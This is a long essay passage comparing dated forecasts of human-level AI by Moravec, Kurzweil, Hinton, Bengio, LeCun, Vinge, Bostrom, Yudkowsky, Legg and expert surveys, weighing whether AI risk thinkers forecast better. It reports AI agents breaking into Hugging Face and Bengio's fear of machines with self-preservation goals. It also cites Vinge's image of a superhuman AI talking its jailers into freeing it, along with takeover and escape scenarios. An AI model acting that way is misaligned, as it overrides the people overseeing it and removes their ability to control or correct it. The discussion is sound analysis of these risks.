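Hinton gave one further reason, which also has roots in the Ford interview. He had explained in 2018 that one person can't give another the strengths of the connections in their brain, and that the numbers would be useless in a differently wired head anyway. People therefore have to teach each other slowly, by example. Identical copies of a digital network can each learn something different and then share all of it. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, this ability and the speed at which language models were improving had led him to sound the alarm. "My guess is that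 they will take over," he told his audience in October 2023, adding that he hoped he was wrong.

Bengio's views changed more. In 2018 he told Ford that scenarios of runaway superintelligence were "science fiction", incompatible with how people then built AI, and a distraction from autonomous weapons and political manipulation. He allowed only that things might be different in a few decades. His timeline later shortened from decades or centuries to as little as five years, so he no longer had that reason to put the question off. In 2023 he told Time how hard it was to realise that work he had believed good for humanity "may actually be catastrophic". *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in May that Bengio feared machines with "preservation goals" of their own and put the danger within ten years.

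LeCun rejected the fear of AI takeover in 2018 and still does. His best-known line is that the desire to take over the world goes with testosterone rather than intelligence. Ford objected that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on such a desire, only on a machine pursuing a goal in harmful ways. LeCun's better reply was that engineers will train machines to behave well, as parents train children, rather than fix their motives once and for all in advance. He compared the worriers to people who worry about brakes and seat belts before anyone has invented the engine. He also expected friction to slow progress, and thought that a specialised machine could always defeat a general one that misbehaved.

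The argument from training matters most, and the evidence on it is worrying. OpenAI trains its models to behave, but hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and they did not need a desire for power to do so. LeCun would answer that those agents were language models, which he thinks people can't make safe or fully intelligent, and that his own design would build limits on behaviour into the system. Nobody has yet built a version capable enough to test that.

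Schmidhuber expects machines to escape human control and doesn't mind. He told the *Guardian* in 2017 that they would take about as much interest in people as people take in ants. He thinks intelligent beings are most interested in others like themselves, and that the most capable machines will leave Earth for places with more resources, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. In May 2023, when Hinton's resignation was in the news, Schmidhuber told the same newspaper that the rise of AI was inevitable, that nearly all of the research aims to make lives longer, healthier and easier, and that people could use good systems to counter harmful ones.

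Schmidhuber's comparison of people to ants is a strange source of comfort. People don't hate ants, but they pave over nests without a thought when they want a road. Machines on their way to the asteroid belt would have to start from Earth, using the nearest materials and energy, and a brief period of indifference could be enough to do people similar harm. Schmidhuber's calm also can't come from thinking the machines are far away, since in 2015 he expected them some 30 years sooner than Hinton did.

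## What AI risk thinkers and surveyed experts expected in the same years

The deep-learning pioneers' dates differ too much for any one to represent expert opinion. Judging whether AI risk thinkers did better requires comparing their dated forecasts, in the original wording, with those of ordinary researchers who all answered the same question at about the same time.

### Vinge and Bostrom: dates built on Moravec's numbers

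In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good made one of the earliest forecasts to come with a warning. He wrote that people would more likely than not build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century, which did not happen. He said it would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good at a NASA symposium almost thirty years later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because he had heard the complaint that AI enthusiasts always say "thirty years", he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, citing Moravec's *Mind Children*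 for that trend.

The event he had in mind could come about through human-level AI, but also through large computer networks, people working very closely with computers, or biology. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building a mind from scratch, and that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Because he defined the event so loosely, people may still disagree in 2031 about whether he was right.

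Vinge distinguished more carefully than the young Moravec between having powerful enough hardware and having AI. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain, though he didn't say by how much. He also described a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer company, where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, hardware would match the brain about 35 years later on the second estimate than on the first.

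Vinge thought that human extinction was possible and that nobody could reliably confine a superhuman machine. He compared such a machine to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers and will eventually give them "helpful advice" that sets him free. He saw no way to stop people from developing these machines, because competition would reward whoever went ahead, but he thought people could still influence how the development began.

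Five years later Nick Bostrom made a similar argument with more arithmetic. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set out the case for expecting machines much smarter than the best human brains in the first third of the twenty-first century. He bracketed the brain's computing power between two estimates:

- The lower one was Moravec's 10^14 operations per second, from the retina.
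- For the upper one he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and about 5 bits per signal, and wrote the result as 10^17. (The product is nearer 2.5 × 10^17.)

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, about six doublings short of the lower figure and sixteen short of the upper one. Assuming a doubling every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

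Both hardware forecasts came true. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, as Bostrom noted in a postscript, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018. Bostrom also chose a better measure than Moravec's home computer. In 2000 he wrote that anyone guessing the date of superintelligence should ask how much computing power a sum like $100 million buys. But like Moravec, he left out the cost of training.

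His forecasts about software were less accurate. He made "a wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning rules well enough for engineers to copy them. He doubted that backpropagation would be enough, because it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". Engineers now use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of connections.

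In 2008 Bostrom explained that he had outlined the case for an early date without denying that there was a case against it, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. Only part of the paper is about risk. He raised the possibility that superintelligence would threaten human survival while discussing whether people would choose to build it, and he called it contentious whether programmers could guarantee that it would do no harm.

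### Yudkowsky's early dates

Yudkowsky's best-known remarks on timing are his 2021 criticisms of compute-based forecasts, but he had once made such a forecast himself. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he began as a teenager in 1996, he used current computing speeds, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power to calculate that computers would match the brain in 2021. He added that he would like to do it sooner. He wanted to hasten superhuman AI and did not yet see it as the main danger, so by the definition used here he was an outside forecaster at the time.

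In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to build a self-improving AI. In its plans from about 2001, the institute predicted that its small team would produce an AI that reached "transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. This forecast rested more on the team's own ideas than on computing power. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky still held that a small group with modest hardware might find the key insights, and that its AI might then improve itself to far beyond human level in a very short time.

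Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, cited both episodes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 June 2022. He also cited Yudkowsky's prediction, made by 1999, that nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and wipe out humanity by default. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers in the field.

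In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that AI could improve itself in a rapid jump and that a team with modest hardware could build advanced AI first. The most capable systems have instead come from companies that spend billions of dollars on computing, as Moravec's and Schmidhuber's forecasts would have suggested. A defender can reply that AI systems have only begun to help improve themselves, so the rapid jump could still happen. That would support his view of how fast AI might improve, but not his view about hardware.

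Readers objected to the post at length, and Garfinkel responded by listing its faults. He said he should have explained how he chose the examples. He had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the AI risk community, formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record, and later written down the first cases that came to mind. He had meant to say that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided every stage of Yudkowsky's career, but dropped that claim when he realised that his sample was very plausibly biased and that further thought might turn up successes. He also admitted that he had not properly argued for his conclusion about how far to defer.

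Garfinkel stood by the charge of "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions". Some readers had compared Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that few people that age decide a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to deal with it. He thought the episode was strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's 2022 predictions about AI.

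Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, made the fullest objection in the comments under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but argued that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made big claims, and that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. He thought a pioneer's record should help people decide which ideas to take seriously, but was a poor guide to exact probabilities. He also thought the community's move towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade was stronger evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

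Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker's probabilities don't necessarily deserve extra weight, and that people who already take the risk seriously need to know whether it is 5% or 99%. Garfinkel has the better case on dates. Ngo's evidence about the community is weak, since many of its members formed their views by reading Yudkowsky. But Ngo is right that any scoring of this kind favours people who say little, which also puts Kurzweil, who made hundreds of predictions, at a disadvantage.

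### Legg and Karnofsky

Shane Legg's forecast was the boldest by an AI risk thinker that still looks reasonable. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and became its chief scientist. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong with the blogger Alexander Kruel, he gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He also named AI as his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. That December he wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his prediction unchanged.

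Legg told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 how he had arrived at his 2028 date for human-level AI. In about 2001 he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and became convinced that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this would make scalable learning algorithms more and more valuable, and that in the 2020s people would be able to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. This improved on Kurzweil's own reasoning. Legg gave this account with hindsight, but the date had been on record since at least 2011, and in 2023 he still put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at about 50%.

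Holden Karnofsky, who led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was far more cautious. He had severely criticised Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 and changed his mind about AI risk over the next few years. In May 2016 he wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2036, meaning AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He argued that this chance was high enough for AI to deserve a large share of his organisation's attention.

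Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser had meanwhile reviewed the evidence. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, placed "very little weight" on forecasts that extend computing trends to the level of the brain. His reasons were these:

- Estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude.
- Better algorithms can make up for weak hardware, and huge amounts of computation can make up for crude algorithms, so no single level of computing power marks the threshold.
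- Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain for quite a while, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that fended for itself and built a home with others.

The forecasts differed. One version of Moravec's method implied that hardware equal to a brain already cost about $3 an hour, while others gave key dates from about 2019 to 2087. In 2009, Moravec had said that a $1,000 machine equal to the brain was 20 to 30 years away, later than he had forecast in 1998.

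Muehlhauser also cited a study of past technology forecasts in which quantitative trend analysis had usually beaten expert judgement, but he objected that operations per second were too narrow a trend to base the forecast on. His own 70% confidence interval put human-level AI 10 to 120 years away, between 2025 and 2135, and he called this estimate unstable. He had run MIRI until a few months earlier, so people close to Yudkowsky did not necessarily expect early dates. Open Philanthropy, where he worked after MIRI, later gave compute far more weight in Cotra's 2020 report.

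### Surveys of researchers since 1973

The earliest survey that Muehlhauser found dates from 1973, when Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked British and American computer scientists in or near the field how long human-level computing would take. Almost all expected it to take more than twenty years, and they split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and longer. A year later Moravec suggested that a large enough project could achieve it in ten years, so the typical computer scientist was much closer to the truth.

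Most later surveys covered small or self-selected groups. Muehlhauser trusted only part of one, the replies from leading AI scientists in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey that the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to the 100 most-cited living AI scientists, and 29 replied. The survey asked for the years by which machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070. The mean for 50% was 2072, with a standard deviation of 110 years, because a few people gave very late dates. To check whether only optimists had replied, Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 people who had ignored the survey. Two answered, and both expected AI sooner than the group did, which is slight evidence that the replies were not skewed toward optimists.

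In 2016 Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, and four colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. Of these, 352 answered, and Scott Alexander later judged their shorter-term predictions about right. Grace's group has repeated the survey three times. The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore jobs such as jury service in which being human is itself an advantage. They are asked separately when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

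| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Each respondent gives three points, such as the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. To get these dates, Grace's group fits a smooth curve to each person's points, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. The dates are therefore not the median respondent's answers.

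Between 2016 and 2022, the average date by which researchers expected machines to do every task moved only two years earlier, even though OpenAI published its scaling laws and GPT-3 during that time. The 2022 survey closed a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A year later the date had moved another twelve years earlier, and by the end of 2024 another five. Like Hinton and Bengio, the typical researcher changed his mind after seeing what the systems could do. Expectations also differed widely by region. In 2016, researchers from Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, and those from North America within 74.

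According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, Grace's group sent invitations for the latest survey round to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues. If people who see the newest systems first expect faster progress, the survey's forecast date is too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an opposite bias, that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to work in the field. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published.

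### How the wording changes the answer

The two columns of dates in the survey table contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task they can do every occupation. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but in every round it has been 56 to 105 years later. Participants answer random subsets of the questions, so similar groups of researchers give these different dates for nearly the same event. According to Portfolio, Grace's group don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and wordings explain part of it.

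One likely reason is the order of the questions. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents give dates for particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and think of an occupation that machines would be among the last to take over. Having just pictured the hardest case, they will probably name a later year than respondents who read only the abstract phrase "every task".

The form of the question has a smaller effect. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which an event will have a given probability, and others for the probability that it will have happened by a given year. The second form has tended to produce later dates. Someone given a date ten years away can answer "5%" without much thought, but someone asked when the chance will reach 10% has to name a year.

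From the same survey, a journalist can quote 2042 to show that experts expect human-level AI soon, or 2098 to show that they don't. Public discussion has mostly used the series with the earlier dates, which makes mainstream researchers look closer to the AI risk thinkers than the later dates would.

### Side by side before 2017

| Forecaster | Year | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence by any route | between 2005 and 2030 |
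| Bostrom | 2008 | superintelligence | under 50% by 2033 |
| Legg | 2011 | human-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2028 |
| 29 of the most-cited AI scientists | 2012–13 | machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person | 10% by 2024, 50% by 2050 |
| Muehlhauser | 2015 | machines that can do nearly all occupations at median skill | 70% chance of a date between 2025 and 2135 |
| Karnofsky | 2016 | AI as important as the industrial revolution | at least 10% by 2036 |
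| 352 machine-learning researchers | 2016 | machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 10% by 2025, 50% by 2061 |

Only Vinge and Legg gave clearly earlier dates than the surveyed researchers, and neither date has passed yet. Bostrom's statement is compatible with every survey. Karnofsky's forecast was, if anything, more conservative than the researchers', who gave the same 10% chance to a more demanding event by an earlier year, though he did say "at least" 10%. In 2016 he and the average machine-learning researcher could have agreed about the dates, but he differed in thinking that a 10% chance was a reason to act.

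The dates also have overlapping sources. Vinge and Bostrom took the hardware trend or the brain estimate from Moravec, and Legg took the trend from Kurzweil. Muehlhauser noticed that expert opinion agreed closely with simple hardware extrapolations, and suspected that this was partly because Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations had been widely known for years and had influenced the experts. If so, the surveys don't independently confirm the outside forecasts, and mainstream researchers might have disagreed with those forecasts more if they had never heard of them.

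### The collected predictions

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the first statistical study of such forecasts, *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. They used a collection of 257 published predictions about AI, dating back to 1950 and assembled for Yudkowsky's institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and they reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, for example. More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were writing. They found no sign of another supposed habit, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

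Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but this result was a mistake. In 2016 AI Impacts pointed out that the spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. The two had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at their date, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". An expert who used a model would have been counted as a non-expert, and a layman who relied on an expert might have been counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Muehlhauser removed the claim from his review that July.

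AI Impacts cleaned up the data and recorded two years for each prediction instead of one: the last year before which the person thought AI less likely than not, and the first year after which they thought it more likely than not. This stops a statement such as "not before 2040" from counting as a forecast of 2040. AI Impacts found that researchers who worked specifically on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. Futurists expected it about as soon as the researchers on general AI, and everyone else expected it later than the AI researchers did.

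Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions in the collection came from only three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He also found that the typical predicted date moved about one year later with each year that passed, staying 10 to 50 years away. He suspected that people with no real idea choose from that range because an earlier date needs a visible path and a later one seems overconfident.

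AI Impacts compared the collection with the polls and found that people who volunteer a date in public also tend to give earlier ones than similar people who answer a survey. Vinge, Legg, Moravec and Kurzweil all volunteered their forecasts, so comparing them with surveys makes both the AI risk thinkers and the outside forecasters look bolder, relative to ordinary researchers, than they would if everyone had answered the same questionnaire.

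## Do these forecasts undercut the claim?

The table compares the main forecasters on date, compute, method, first abilities and danger, using what each person said around the year shown. The last four were AI risk thinkers at the time. Yudkowsky's entries come from his debate with Robin Hanson between 2008 and 2013. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post, checks the predictions both men made in that debate.

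| Forecaster | Date | Compute | Method | First abilities | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | home computer equal to a brain before 2030, humanlike robots by 2040 or 2050 | 10^14 operations per second for $1,000, to run | learning programs, but not neural networks | chores, then learning, then reasoning | machines will replace people, which he welcomed |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2029 | 2 × 10^16 operations per second for $1,000, to run | copying the brain from scans | speech recognition and translation, then conversation | serious but manageable |
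| Sutton, 2015 | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | no figure, only a doubling every eighteen months | learning from experience | predicting and controlling what a robot senses | power will pass to machines, and people should share it |
| Schmidhuber, 2015 | about 2040 | a cheap network with 10^14 connections | neural networks | not given | machines will escape control and lose interest in people |
| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | none | training compute, planned from a curve | larger neural networks and more data | speech and images, going by their curves | not discussed |
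| Hinton, 2015 | 2070 or later | none given | neural networks | conversation and common sense | people would probably lose control, but not soon |
| LeCun, 2018 | 50 to 100 years away | none given | learning by prediction, mainly from video | a baby's grasp of the physical world | dismissed |
| Vinge, 1993 | between 2005 and 2030 | substantially more than the brain's | several routes | people working closely with computers | extinction possible |
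| Bostrom, 1998 | a case for before 2033 | 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second on a supercomputer, to run | copying the brain's learning rules | not given | a possible threat to survival |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | no decade, but probably this century | perhaps a desktop computer of 2008, or even 1996 | deep insights, then self-improvement | improving its own design | catastrophe unless its makers solve safety first |
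| Legg, 2011 | 50% by 2028 | steady exponential growth | learning algorithms that scale | not given | his number one risk for the century |

The dates follow people's views about computing power much more closely than their views about danger. Moravec, Kurzweil, Sutton, Schmidhuber, Vinge and Legg all relied on the falling price of computing, and all six thought that human-level AI, or something beyond it, was at least as likely as not by about 2050. Kurzweil was hopeful and Legg was worried, yet their dates are a year apart. Hinton and LeCun, who thought that important ideas were still missing, gave much later dates. Yudkowsky, the most alarmed of all, told Hanson "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". People, including many who weren't worried about AI, expected it early because they took hardware trends seriously.

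Nobody in the table described the systems that arrived, which are neural networks that learn first by predicting human writing and then from rewards for completing tasks. Several people got part of this right. Hinton and Schmidhuber backed neural networks, LeCun saw that they would learn by prediction, and Hestness and colleagues measured the resources needed to train them. Moravec foresaw that machines would be expensive to train but cheap to copy, and Kurzweil foresaw that they would read everything. Among the risk thinkers, Legg came closest to describing these systems.

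They also disagreed about which abilities would come first. Moravec told the interviewer Roy Christopher that specialised robots would be at work in many homes by 2008 and general-purpose ones by 2018, and that soon afterwards sceptics could argue their case with "wily conversational programs" (Christopher, in *Hans Moravec*). ChatGPT appeared in 2022, about when he expected such programs, but the general-purpose robots he expected first still haven't arrived. Kurzweil expected more of computers' conversation than Moravec did. In 2014 he predicted that computers of 2029 would be able to be funny, romantic and loving (quoted in Mind Matters, *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost*, 2021).

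### Better than mainstream experts, but not alone

Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts don't undercut the claim that AI risk thinkers forecast progress better than mainstream experts, because risk thinkers can beat the average researcher without being the only ones to do so. Since 2016, surveyed researchers have moved their date for machines that can do every task from 2061 to 2042, closer to Legg's. But Asterisk checked the same researchers' nearer-term predictions and found them about right, and several early risk thinkers did much worse than Legg.

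The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson is a useful test, because both men thought that machine intelligence would transform the world and they disagreed about how. Yudkowsky expected "FOOM", in which one AI improves itself within weeks or hours until it is far more capable than anything else. Hanson expected the improvement to spread across a whole economy of machines and their owners. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the predictions that events have since tested:

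- Yudkowsky rightly dismissed Cyc, a huge database of facts that programmers enter by hand, which Hanson thought promising.
- He was also closer to the truth in expecting AI to arrive before computer simulations of scanned human brains, though both men were unsure.
- He thought AI systems would find it hard to share what they had learned, or to benefit from improvements made to other systems. Hanson expected designs to converge and sharing to become easy, as happened when most of the field adopted the transformer.
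- He thought algorithms mattered much more than compute. Hanson thought AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously.

The post concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. The last disagreement matters most here. Yudkowsky guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop computer, and perhaps a 1996 one, and he dismissed Moravec's and Kurzweil's reasoning about brain-sized compute. Anyone who believed him would have been very surprised by the years from 2012 to 2020, when training compute doubled about every six months and that growth brought most of the progress. So the best-known risk thinker did worse on the trend that drove AI than two people who weren't worried. The claim describes the whole group poorly, though one can still defend it for particular people and years, such as Legg in 2011 or Kokotajlo in 2021.

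The claim that only AI risk thinkers foresaw AI's progress is false. Both the dates and the reasoning in outsiders' forecasts held up at least as well as those of the risk thinkers. Sutton presented his reasoning to a conference of risk thinkers in 2015.

Matthews admires the people he met at a 2015 conference for making a heavy personal bet on AI. But Moravec, Hinton and Sutton bet their careers on it decades earlier, when the odds looked worse. This counts against a narrower version of the claim, that risk thinkers were the only ones who acted on what they saw. The people at the conference did differ from those three in preparing for AI to be dangerous, but that is true of AI risk thinkers by definition.

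### How much should a good forecast raise trust?

Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to the worried view of AI and 80% to the unworried view, and then checks how often forecasts made from each view came true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies each starting chance by the share of forecasts that came true. If the worried were right 60% of the time and the unworried 15%, which is four times less often, the sum is:

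- worried: 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12
- unworried: 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12
- new chance that the worried view is correct: 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.12) = 50%

If the unworried were also right 60% of the time, their product would be 0.48, and the probability of the worried view would stay at 0.12 ÷ 0.60 = 20%. Only the ratio between the two success rates matters, so even an excellent record isn't evidence of danger if the people who saw no danger have an equally good one.

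Moravec, Kurzweil and Sutton complicate this because some people were unworried because they expected slow progress, while others expected fast progress and were still unworried. Suppose the reader splits the 80% into 60% for the first view and 20% for the second, and that people who expected fast progress were right 60% of the time whether or not they worried. The three products are 0.12 for the worried, 0.09 for those who expected slow progress and 0.12 for the unworried who expected fast progress. The probability of the worried view then rises to 0.12 ÷ 0.33, or about 36%. So successful forecasts from outside the AI risk community weaken the track-record argument but don't defeat it, and how much they weaken it depends on how plausible the reader already found rapid and safe progress.

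These numbers are invented, but one large experiment produced real ones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters to predict events ranging from AI test scores to nuclear war. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. AI improved faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

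| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

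The experts on AI were also more worried about extinction from AI than the superforecasters were. A reader who starts at 20% and applies the average ratio of 2.5 would therefore rise to about 39%. It would be a mistake to multiply the four ratios, which would give 65 and take the same reader to 94%, because the four results mostly reflect the same fact. Language models improved quickly, and whoever expected that did better on every row.

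Even 39% is probably too high. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, and there they were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. People who expect rapid progress in their own field will look insightful if progress there turns out to be rapid. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on all 38 questions and their beliefs about long-run risks. That result is weak too, since few of the questions were about AI and the forecasters differed little in accuracy. Still, it doesn't support the idea that good short-term forecasters agree about those risks.

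Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a formula that extended current trends. This should make us less impressed by anyone who forecast by extending a trend, whether or not they were worried about AI.

Defenders of the track-record argument can fairly reply that rapid progress counts against everyone who was unworried only because AI seemed far away. This is the 60% that shrinks in the calculation above. But the argument doesn't help us choose between worried and unworried people who both expected rapid progress.

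The argument also supports views that contradict one another. One reader of Matthews' essay argued that the trust he now gives the AI risk community should extend to people who think AI systems may deserve moral consideration. If a correct forecast of progress lends credibility to whatever else the forecaster believes, it also supports Moravec's view that people should make way for robots, and Kurzweil's view that people will merge with machines and be fine. Matthews makes a more careful claim. He writes that his mistake was not that he failed to share the exact assessment of AI's dangers held by the people he met, who disagreed among themselves. His lesson is to listen to people with strange predictions and a serious case, which applies to Sutton as much as to Yudkowsky.

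### Forecasts that share a source

Agreement among these forecasters is weaker evidence than it would be if they had different reasons for their forecasts. They often shared reasons because they had read one another. Vinge, Bostrom and Sutton all borrowed from Moravec, and Legg borrowed from Kurzweil. When Katja Grace's group checked the price of computing in 2015, it compared its results with an extrapolation of Moravec's graph and found them "pretty consistent" (Grace (2015)).

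An outsider's successful forecast and a risk thinker's may both rest on one man's chart, so they aren't two separate confirmations that compute sets the pace of AI. But the borrowing does more to weaken the claim that the risk community had special foresight. The part of its early forecasts that came true was largely the hardware trend, which it took from people who weren't worried about AI. Its most distinctive early prediction, that a small team would build a self-improving AI on modest hardware and that this one AI would suddenly jump ahead, has not come true.

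AI risk thinkers also helped bring about the progress they had predicted. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a reply to Matthews, henryaj points out that Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, turned a text predictor into a useful assistant. He adds that a small group of effective altruists worked out scaling laws early, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. He also cites the journalist Karen Hao's account that Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted to use all ten thousand graphics processors in a new supercomputer for one language model, though many colleagues doubted it would work.

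A forecast is less impressive when the forecaster can make it come true. Someone who predicts that large networks will succeed and then persuades a company to build one has shown conviction and influence as well as foresight. Henryaj concedes that it might all have happened anyway, and the outsiders' history suggests that much of it would have. Google was already training networks on thousands of processor cores in 2011, and Baidu published its curves more than two years before OpenAI's scaling laws. Large language models would still have come without the risk thinkers, though probably somewhat later.

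### Who gets remembered

People remember Moravec and Kurzweil because they now look right, and they forget the many confident forecasters who were wrong. Open Philanthropy (2016) reviewed histories of AI and found that some of the earliest AI researchers thought human-level machines might take only a couple of decades. Mind Matters repeats a forecast from 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away.

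The same selection can distort a single forecaster's record, since people quote Moravec's later dates and leave out his early misses. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (November 1998), the interviewer said that his 1988 book had placed human-level robots forty years away and his new one still did. Asked whether this would be like fusion power, which always seems to be thirty years off, Moravec answered "Patience" and said that fusion now seemed only ten years away.

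Selection also makes the risk thinkers look better. Their defenders cite Legg's date and Kokotajlo's essay more often than the Singularity Institute's forecast of superhuman AI by about 2010. Matthews says he doesn't remember everyone he met at the 2015 conference. Of the three people he names, one co-founded Anthropic, one shaped the character of its AI model Claude, and one founded a well-known safety research group. Others who attended may have made equally confident bets that failed.

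One difference between the two cases favours the risk thinkers. Moravec and Kurzweil stand out from a crowd of futurists only in hindsight, but the community at the 2015 conference was identifiable beforehand, so anyone could list and score all its members' forecasts, though nobody has. The closest attempt is the collection of 257 predictions assembled for Yudkowsky's institute, but it samples only people who volunteered a date, both inside and outside the community.

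### Outsiders who expected people to be displaced

Moravec and Sutton disagree with AI risk thinkers mainly about whether a future without people in charge would be bad. In a 1995 *Wired* interview with Charles Platt, excerpted by Elon University, Moravec said that by 2040 robots would be able to do every job at least as well as people. He expected machine intelligence to eventually eliminate humans gently and remember them kindly as its creators. According to The Futurist (1999), he looked forward to a long and idyllic retirement for humanity as early as 2050, with unprecedented wealth and health, but thought people might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or pets.

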